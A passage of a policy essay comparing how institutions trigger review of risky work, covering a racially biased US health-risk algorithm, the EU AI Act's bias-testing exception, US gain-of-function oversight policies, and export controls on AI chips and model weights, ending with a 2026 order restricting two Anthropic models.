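The clinical notes would have the same data class in every row. Huang would usually call in an AI expert for the last two versions. He also warns against assuming that "local" means "approved", because a team's own server may lack approval while an outside service has it.

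### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

A score that affects patients' care can be wrong even when their records are well protected. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

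The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The developers had deliberately left race out of the data.

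The fault was that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs as a proxy for the care the patient would need. Sicker people tend to cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues think the likely reasons include barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of its accuracy would have found little wrong. Yet at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

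To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new algorithm might not raise the share as much in practice. When the researchers trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illness.

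Doctors had the final say on many patients but corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the scores alone.

A trigger based on data sensitivity would have selected this project because it used patients' diagnoses. But a privacy reviewer would have checked who could see the records, how secure they were, and whether the developers had collected more than they needed. Leaving out race would have counted in the developers' favour. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to ask what the algorithm predicted and whether that was what the hospital wanted to know. Without those questions, the institution would have recorded a hazardous project as reviewed when nobody had examined the hazard.

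The remedy also had little to do with privacy. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Black patients had more chronic illness than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that excess by 84%.

Elisa Hurley, then director of a US association for research ethics, used this case in PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*. She argued that AI research poses the most serious risk to the people on whom others use the finished system, and a rather low risk to people in the training data. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, similarly see AI as shifting risk from research subjects to larger populations.

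The second half of Hurley's argument is weaker. In PRIMR's *Research Using Secondary Data*, Sara Jordan argues that the highest risks to research participants may now come from reusing existing data, and the re-identification experiments by Lermen and colleagues support her. But even if the hospital's records had been perfectly secure, no more Black patients would have got a place in the programme.

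### Testing for bias takes sensitive data

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias because the hospital had recorded patients' race. If the hospital had deleted that data to protect privacy, the algorithm would have produced the same scores, but the researchers could not have compared them by race.

Leaving a protected attribute out of a model doesn't make the model fair, because other data can carry the same bias. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that helps judges decide on parole. Its developers might remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number can reflect racial bias in policing.

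A trigger based on data sensitivity can discourage developers from looking for discrimination. Suppose two companies each build a tool that ranks job applicants by their work samples. One also collects applicants' ethnicity and religion to test whether the tool treats them fairly. The other collects neither and does no test. Only the first company has to go through a review, even though it was more careful.

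### The EU's exception for bias testing

The EU's AI Act created an exception to the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data so that developers could detect and correct bias. Originally, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop AI for uses such as hiring, where mistakes can seriously affect people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, widened the exception to include organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, while the GDPR amendments are still under negotiation. EU legislators reasoned that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk category. Their example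 is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

An organisation that relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access
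- no other party receives the data or has access to it
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary

For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law allows them to test for such bias but doesn't require it.

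Read literally, the condition about other parties would stop a company from using this exception to share data with outside researchers like Obermeyer and colleagues. Unless another exception applied, the company would have to test its product itself, and it might prefer not to find problems.

### The case against widening it

Several European civil-society groups opposed the change. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* argues that extending the exception to all AI systems goes against the principles of necessity, proportionality and data minimisation (collecting no more than a task requires). ECNL adds that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to address discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accepts that detecting bias matters, but warns against using bias detection to "normalise the presence of highly sensitive data in AI pipelines". AlgorithmWatch also fears that the GDPR amendments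 will add more exceptions.

Data protection authorities took a milder view. In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommended allowing such processing only where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The European Commission's proposal required the processing to be "necessary", according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, while the final law requires it to be "strictly necessary".

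ECNL is right that there are other methods. A reviewer could have questioned the use of cost as a proxy for need without knowing any patient's race. But without data on race, nobody could have measured how much the proxy disadvantaged Black patients, or shown that the new version removed 84% of the gap.

AlgorithmWatch's objection is harder to answer. None of the six conditions requires outside approval beforehand, so each organisation decides for itself whether it strictly needs the data. Many more organisations may now have a legal reason to hold lists of people's religion or health, and any of those lists could leak and harm the people the tests are meant to protect. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that biased AI can harm people with disabilities, but testing for that bias may require data about their disabilities.

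An organisation could reduce the risk by running the test in its own secure environment and exporting only the error rates for each group. Its review form could ask whether a team wants sensitive data for training or only for testing. The organisation could give teams that want it only for testing a short privacy check, and review more closely those that make decisions about people without testing error rates by group.

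## How biosecurity rules pick experiments for review

US officials first chose which dangerous biological research to review by asking which germs a laboratory kept, much as a university now asks which class of data an AI project uses. Over about twenty years, they moved towards asking what an experiment might produce. This approach can identify hazards that a list of germs leaves out, but someone has to predict the result, and the first prediction usually comes from the scientist who wants to run the experiment.

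### From a list of germs to a list of experiments

Under two laws passed in 2001 and 2002, US laboratories must register if they hold certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. They must also keep the agents physically secure and deny some people access to them. An inspector can compare the register with what is in the freezer, so this rule is about as easy to apply as one based on data class. It is also about as crude, because two laboratories with the same listed virus must both register, even if one is testing a vaccine and the other is trying to make the virus spread faster. The Federal Select Agent Program approves or denies some restricted experiments, but only those that use listed agents.

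The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), better known as the Fink report, proposed selecting experiments for review based on what they would do. It used particular germs only as examples and listed seven "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, hide it from diagnostic tests, or turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

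The proposed procedure was fairly light. Researchers already sent a form to a local biosafety committee before doing genetic engineering, and they would now state on that form whether their project fell into one of the seven groups. Most projects would go ahead after local review, and a national committee would review the difficult ones. The National Academies committee preferred better communication between scientists and government to prohibiting whole areas of research.

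The committee also declined to endorse a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information in the life sciences, which would have been closer to a data-sensitivity rule. It expected such categories to be vague, and thought that discouraging biodefence research would do more damage than an occasional dangerous publication.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) combined the two triggers to pick out dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. A federally funded project came under review if it involved one of 15 listed agents, such as the Ebola virus or botulinum toxin, and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects, most of them close to those in the Fink report. Officials then decided whether someone could directly misuse the results to pose a significant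 threat.

The list of 15 agents kept the first step simple and the number of projects to check manageable. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving these agents between late 2017 and mid-2024. But the policy did not require review of experiments with any other agent, however alarming the expected result.

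A separate framework from 2017 covered research on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. As of July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to its parent department for review under this framework. Three went ahead in modified form and the fourth got no funding. The number may be small because such experiments are rare or because staff did not recognise them, and outsiders can't tell which. GAO recommended that the department publish more about its risk reviews, including how many projects it supports. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

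The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two systems as two categories. Category 1 still required a listed agent and an expected outcome from a second list, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*. Category 2 depended on a prediction about the pathogen. It covered pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. UCLA's *Category 1 Research* adds that it also covered work that could be expected to result in such a pathogen.

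Universities prepared for this policy but never had to apply it. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, the White House ordered a revision or replacement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes. The replacement dropped the list of germs altogether:

| Policy | What the project must involve | What it may produce |
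|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents | One of seven listed effects |
| 2024, Category 1 | A listed agent | A listed outcome |
| 2024, Category 2 | A pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or work expected to result in one | A listed outcome |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | One of seven listed outcomes, with significant negative societal consequences |

### What the 2026 policy selects

In the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, officials describe the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". That is true of the germs, but the experiments still come from a list. The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

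- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

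These are almost the same seven effects as in 2012. However, the 2012 policy made an exception for work that disrupted immunity if the work had a clinical or agricultural justification, and the new list does not. Instead, a footnote has instructions to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

"Biological agent" covers, among much else, any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so ordinary bread mould would qualify. Nearly all the narrowing therefore comes from the second half of the definition, which requires that the research also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm product.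 An information hazard can count too, so an experiment may qualify because of what someone could learn from its published results.

### From attestation to audit

A project can pass through five steps before it gets federal money:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project is, or has the potential to be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may be either, the researcher and the institution's review body carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The body must have at least five members with relevant expertise.
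3. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is considering, and looks for cases that the researchers and their institutions missed.
4. For a potentially dangerous project, the researcher and the review body prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
5. A single independent federal panel examines these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. The agency then decides whether to fund the project.

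The word "potential" determines which projects reach the panel. An outcome has potential if experts in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they aren't confident it will happen. The definition excludes results they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. In effect, a non-trivial likelihood sends a project to the panel and a "substantial risk" rules out federal funding, but the policy gives no number for either threshold.

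It also applies this likelihood test regardless of how severe the harm could be. Most people would want a second opinion on an experiment with a one in a thousand chance of starting a pandemic. But an expert could reasonably call that outcome highly unlikely, and the experiment would then go ahead without the panel's review.

Researchers must keep evaluating their work after receiving funding. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar duty would suit AI projects like the drug-design exercise.

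The panel may also randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. These audits could show how often researchers wrongly answer "no", but there is no minimum, so a panel could comply without auditing any.

Someone who gives a false answer on the form can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Universities therefore have a strong reason to take the form seriously, and probably also to flag harmless projects to be safe.

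The policy leaves the Select Agent rules in force, which is sensible because a list of dangerous germs still works well for preventing theft. The rules also apply to private laboratories, which the funding policies mostly do not.

Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies, but the policy gives conflicting deadlines for it. One passage gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, and another gives them 120 days, until November 17, 2026. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter deadline. NIH is keeping on hold every project it flagged as potentially dangerous until it sets its own requirements, according to both the notice and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page. Universities have until mid-January to set up their review bodies.

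In August, NIH also released a separate draft biosafety policy. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend rules that now cover genetic engineering to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Oversight would then depend on the hazard a laboratory handles rather than the technique it uses. The draft does not explain how to apply the July policy.

### The mousepox surprise

A rule that requires review based on an experiment's outcome works only if someone foresees that outcome. In 2001, Australian researchers announced that they had accidentally created a lethal mousepox virus while looking for a mouse contraceptive. The virus could overcome vaccines and existing immunity in mice. GAO cites a source that raised the possibility of someone changing smallpox in a similar way.

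The record is mixed on whether the result could have been expected, though people often describe it as unforeseeable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* explains that the researchers knew a lethal virus was possible but believed that genetic resistance would protect the mice. BioCentury's *Mouse contraceptives gone bad* (2001), published soon after the announcement, called the lethal result "not surprising" given what scientists knew about immunology.

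The team might therefore have honestly answered "no" on a form like the 2026 attestation. Asking what experts in general would expect is a better test than asking about the team's intentions, which were harmless here. But if the researchers apply the test first and answer "no", outside experts may never see the project. The 2012 policy would not have covered the experiment, because mousepox was not among its 15 agents.

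The newer policy would probably have helped after the experiment. Defeating a vaccine is one of the seven outcomes it covers, so a federally funded team would have had to consider whether to stop and report the result. Review at that point can still influence what the team does next and how it publishes.

### Horsepox and private money

In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta in Canada published how it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature. A US drug company had paid for the work as part of a vaccine project. Critics worried that the publication would make smallpox easier to recreate.

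The 2012 policy did not apply to this work, both because it covered only research that the US government funded or conducted and because horsepox was not on its list. The list did include the viruses that cause smallpox, so officials had recognised the danger that worried the critics, but they had not covered work on a related virus that could lead to the same danger.

The 2026 policy solves the second problem because recreating any extinct agent is one of its seven outcomes. It only partly solves the first. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences research must now evaluate all of its life sciences research, including privately funded projects, and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. But the federal panel reviews only projects that an agency is considering for funding. A company with no federal grants has no duties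 under the policy, although the government strongly encourages it to adopt similar procedures.

The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require further legislation, and a working group is looking at the options. Until then, a team whose project would fail the federal review may be able to find a private sponsor.

### The Boston dispute

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University reported experiments with a hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. An official at NIH's infectious disease institute said the institute would have liked to hear about the experiments beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for them itself, that its biosafety committee had approved them, and that it had no obligation to tell the institute. NIH grants had supported some of the tools the team used, so it was less clear who had paid for the research.

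The two sides also disagreed about whether the experiments had made a virus more dangerous. In mice, the hybrid was deadlier than the Omicron variant but less deadly than the original strain, so the answer could depend on which of the two it was compared with.

The new policy requires a university with federal life sciences funding to evaluate its privately funded work too, which settles part of the argument about money. The argument about comparison remains open because the policy's definition refers to making an agent "more dangerous" without specifying which strain to use as the baseline when a project combines two.

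Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that a federal advisory board had already proposed reviewing research on more pathogens than those with a high fatality rate. COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects, but it infected so many that the death toll was enormous. A review trigger based on fatality rate would have missed that danger.

### Terms that reviewers could not apply

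People who agree on the facts of an experiment may still disagree about whether a rule covers it. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance. The people who would have had to apply the policy thought less highly of it.

In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the policy's goals but found it wordy and hard to understand, with important terms undefined. One worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules very differently. Another said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this".

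The organisers had invited the participants through professional networks, so the workshop does not show how common these views were. It also took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect, when the funding agencies had not yet explained much of it. But participants identified a real problem with replacing a list with a judgement. Each university may decide slightly differently which experiments need review.

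Gillum and colleagues report that participants wanted more precise definitions and practical examples. Providing them seems the best remedy for the 2026 policy too. Agencies could publish a set of past experiments, including harmless ones, and explain which would go to the panel and why.

### The dispute over the 2026 policy

Many scientists think the new trigger is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that ending that research would weaken the response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*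 (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks which specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

The projects already on hold give these critics some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The holds on the tuberculosis projects may well be false alarms. However, agencies selected the 40 projects under the 2025 order, before the new definitions existed, and the panel could still release them.

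Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he wants strict controls. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher. According to Huxiu, she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

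ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. ASPR adds that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends it on three principles, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026): some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical research system must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report them.

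The claim of clarity is hard to accept when two central terms are "non-trivial" and "significant". Bhattacharya's point about accountability is better. Before the policy came out, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* argued for moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. An agency that wants a scientific result has some reason to underestimate the danger of getting it. The new panel can only make recommendations, so the agency keeps the final decision, but it must at least hear from someone outside.

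The acceptable number of false alarms depends partly on the value of the research, which experts dispute. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, seven said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Seven agreed that it can pose safety and security risks. GAO chose people with a range of views, so the even split on vaccines does not measure opinion in the field, but it does explain why experts differ on whether a review delay is tolerable.

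### Designs that exist only on a computer

The 2026 policy treats AI mainly as a source of ideas for laboratory work. If a researcher uses a model to design a modified virus and then proposes to make it, the usual definitions apply to the proposal. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a foreign institution or person on a government list, or research in a listed country. The permitted work expressly includes developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

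For computational work, the rules therefore select projects by who takes part. A federally funded team at a US university could build a model that designs pathogens, but the same project would be ineligible for funding if a listed foreign institute took part, even though the model's capability would be the same.

There are good reasons to wait until the laboratory stage to review a project. A design on a screen can't infect anyone, many designs would fail, and making one takes materials and skill. Reviewing every computational biology project would also produce many false alarms. Officials have known that software could matter since at least 2022, when, as Zimmer and Mueller reported, the advisory board was discussing programs that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster. Under the new policy, an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology, but it has no stated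 role in approving projects.

The weakness is that the people who build a model may not be the ones who use it. Once the developers publish the weights, users may include people who never apply for a federal grant. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA could catch some of them. According to Nextgov, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to make such screening mandatory. The Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would apply earlier, to the training data. The July policy does neither, and first checks a dangerous design when a researcher seeking federal money proposes to make it, provided the researcher fills in the form correctly.

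## How export controls sort technology

Export controls require a government licence before someone sends certain goods, software or know-how to another country, and the government reviews the export through the licence application. An engineer can often tell whether an item needs a licence by measuring it, for example by checking how fast a chip calculates, whereas the 2026 biosecurity policy requires a scientist to predict what an experiment will produce.

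The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules for civilian items that also have military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to nearly everything in the United States, US-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Most of these items can go to most countries without a licence, and exporters follow a series of steps to identify the exceptions.

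### From a measurement to a licence

1. The exporter compares the item's technical specifications with the entries on the Commerce Control List.
2. If the item matches an entry, it takes that entry's control number. Advanced AI chips, for example, are 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. An item that matches no entry is called EAR99.
3. The entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism.
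4. The exporter checks whether that reason requires a licence for the destination. The same item may need one for China but not for Canada.
5. The exporter also checks who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Catch-all rules can require a licence even for an EAR99 item, for instance if the exporter knows it will help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule.

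Two exporters who measure the same chip correctly should get the same answer from the first four steps. The biosafety officers who worried about universities interpreting the same policy differently had no such number. The fifth step is harder because it depends on other people's intentions, but without it an exporter could sell an ordinary pump to a weapons plant because the pump was not on a list.

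### Information and what it helps to make

The regulations also cover information, which they call "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon agency DTSA, reproduces the legal definition, which is information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. According to *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from the US national laboratory SLAC, development includes every stage before serial production, such as design research, and production includes assembly and testing.

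According to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, the control on information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the control list depends on that item. The process settings for making a controlled chip are therefore controlled because the chip is. A psychiatric record isn't needed to make anything on the list, so it falls outside the regulations, however private it is.

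A data classification might put the process settings and the psychiatric record in the same confidential class. Export control separates them by what someone could make with the information, which is close to the question about capability that data forms leave out. However, it relies on officials having already listed the dangerous product, which is possible for known chemical weapons but difficult for a new molecule that a drug-design model has just proposed.

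Information can also count as exported without leaving the country. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's home country. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a release can happen through a conversation or an inspection that reveals the technology. A university laboratory may therefore need a licence to show a visiting foreign researcher how a controlled instrument works.

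### Information that is already public

Export controls exempt most published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library or presenting it at an open conference is enough. Submitting a manuscript or dataset to a journal also counts, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

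A second exclusion protects universities. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts fundamental research results that researchers intend to publish. It doesn't exempt controlled technology that researchers receive for the work. If a company lends a laboratory secret design files, the files stay controlled even though the laboratory's paper can circulate freely.

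An official first asks what the information helps to make, but the exclusions exempt public information whatever the answer, so the data's status matters again. Pittsburgh lets staff put public data into any AI tool because public data can't leak. The argument for the export exclusion is similar, since a licence requirement can't keep information from foreigners who can already download it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a constitutional reason, the value that the First Amendment places on free access to information.

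There are good reasons to leave old publications uncontrolled, but applying the same rule to new ones has an odd result. An engineer may need a licence to email a controlled design to one colleague abroad, yet posting it publicly usually removes it from the regulations, even though far more people could then misuse it and the design is just as useful to them.

Congress and the agencies have not always exempted published material from export controls. Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Published encryption software can also remain controlled unless it meets further conditions. BIS exempts a printed book of encryption source code but not the same code on a disk. The firearms exception is the more useful precedent for AI because it depends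 on what the file lets a person do immediately. An institution could likewise ask whether a public dataset or model gives its users a dangerous ability, instead of approving it because it is public.

### Chips built to fit under the threshold

AI chips show how well a numerical trigger works when the people it regulates can redesign the product. The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule restricted sales to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

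The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

Nvidia then produced the A800 for China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence under the chip rule. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, had a score more than three times the threshold, but the Chinese version, the H800, had slower connections and was also exempt.

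In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange, so any chip that scored at least 4,800 was covered. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips that together did the work of a restricted one. The controls now also covered chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

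Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just 32 points below the first of these lower thresholds. Its density, about 2.9, was also below the second.

| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Covered by 2022 rule | Covered by 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
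| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The 2023 rule had some effect, since the H20 had less than a sixth of the H800's processing score. But the H20 also had very fast memory, which is very important for running a finished model, and neither rule measured memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials had no useful thresholds left, so they used their power to restrict a named product. By July they had said they would approve sales.

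Until January 2026, the department presumed it would refuse applications to sell more powerful chips to China. It now considers applications individually if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a transfer rate of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, although it scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Sellers still have to apply, so the government reviews the same sales as before but has changed which ones it considers acceptable.

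Nvidia broke no rule by designing chips to fit the thresholds, and with a clear threshold a company knows exactly what it may sell. But a company can change the measured feature and keep much of the chip's usefulness, just as a research team can delete names from a dataset and keep much of its usefulness. The 2023 revision made this harder by measuring something closer to the work the chips do, but it took a year, and Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in the meantime. Regulators who use such thresholds should expect to revise them regularly and should watch for products that fall just below them.

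### A threshold for model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration applied a similar approach to AI models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) justified this on the grounds that advanced models could help malicious users develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. A new control number, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

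Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure that some AI laws also use. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The threshold was about twice the compute developers had used for the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model.

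Exporting covered weights would have required a licence for any destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and regions. To use the exception, these companies would have had to store the weights under specified security measures and keep them out of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally have refused licences to companies based elsewhere.

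The rule exempted any model whose weights were widely available. It also exempted an unpublished model that was less powerful than the best published one, even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. The threshold would therefore rise whenever someone released a stronger open model. This made sense, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that a single developer, possibly in China, could end the controls on US companies' models by publishing a more capable one.

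When a company trained a published model further and kept the result private, the BIS rule covered the new model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the published model had used 3 × 10^26 operations, the company could add another 10^26, exactly a quarter of the new total, without needing a licence. The rule allowed the same amount for a model built from scratch, but this model would have received four times as much training in total.

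BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) stated that its conditions for approved foreign data centres did not prohibit giving customers access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. They also did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights. The aim was to control who held a copy of the weights, so the conditions did not target foreign companies that only sent questions to an American server.

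The freedom to publish left a large gap in the rule. It would have required a licence to send covered weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them online for every company there to download. Once weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, and requiring a licence later doesn't remove those copies, so the only useful time to review such a model is before its first release.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the government had given up its only written test for deciding which AI models needed an export licence.

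### The order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version.

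The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off every American customer. To comply, the company shut both models down for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The letter relied on two legal powers. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern, and that an export control expert said the department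 had never used the first power before.

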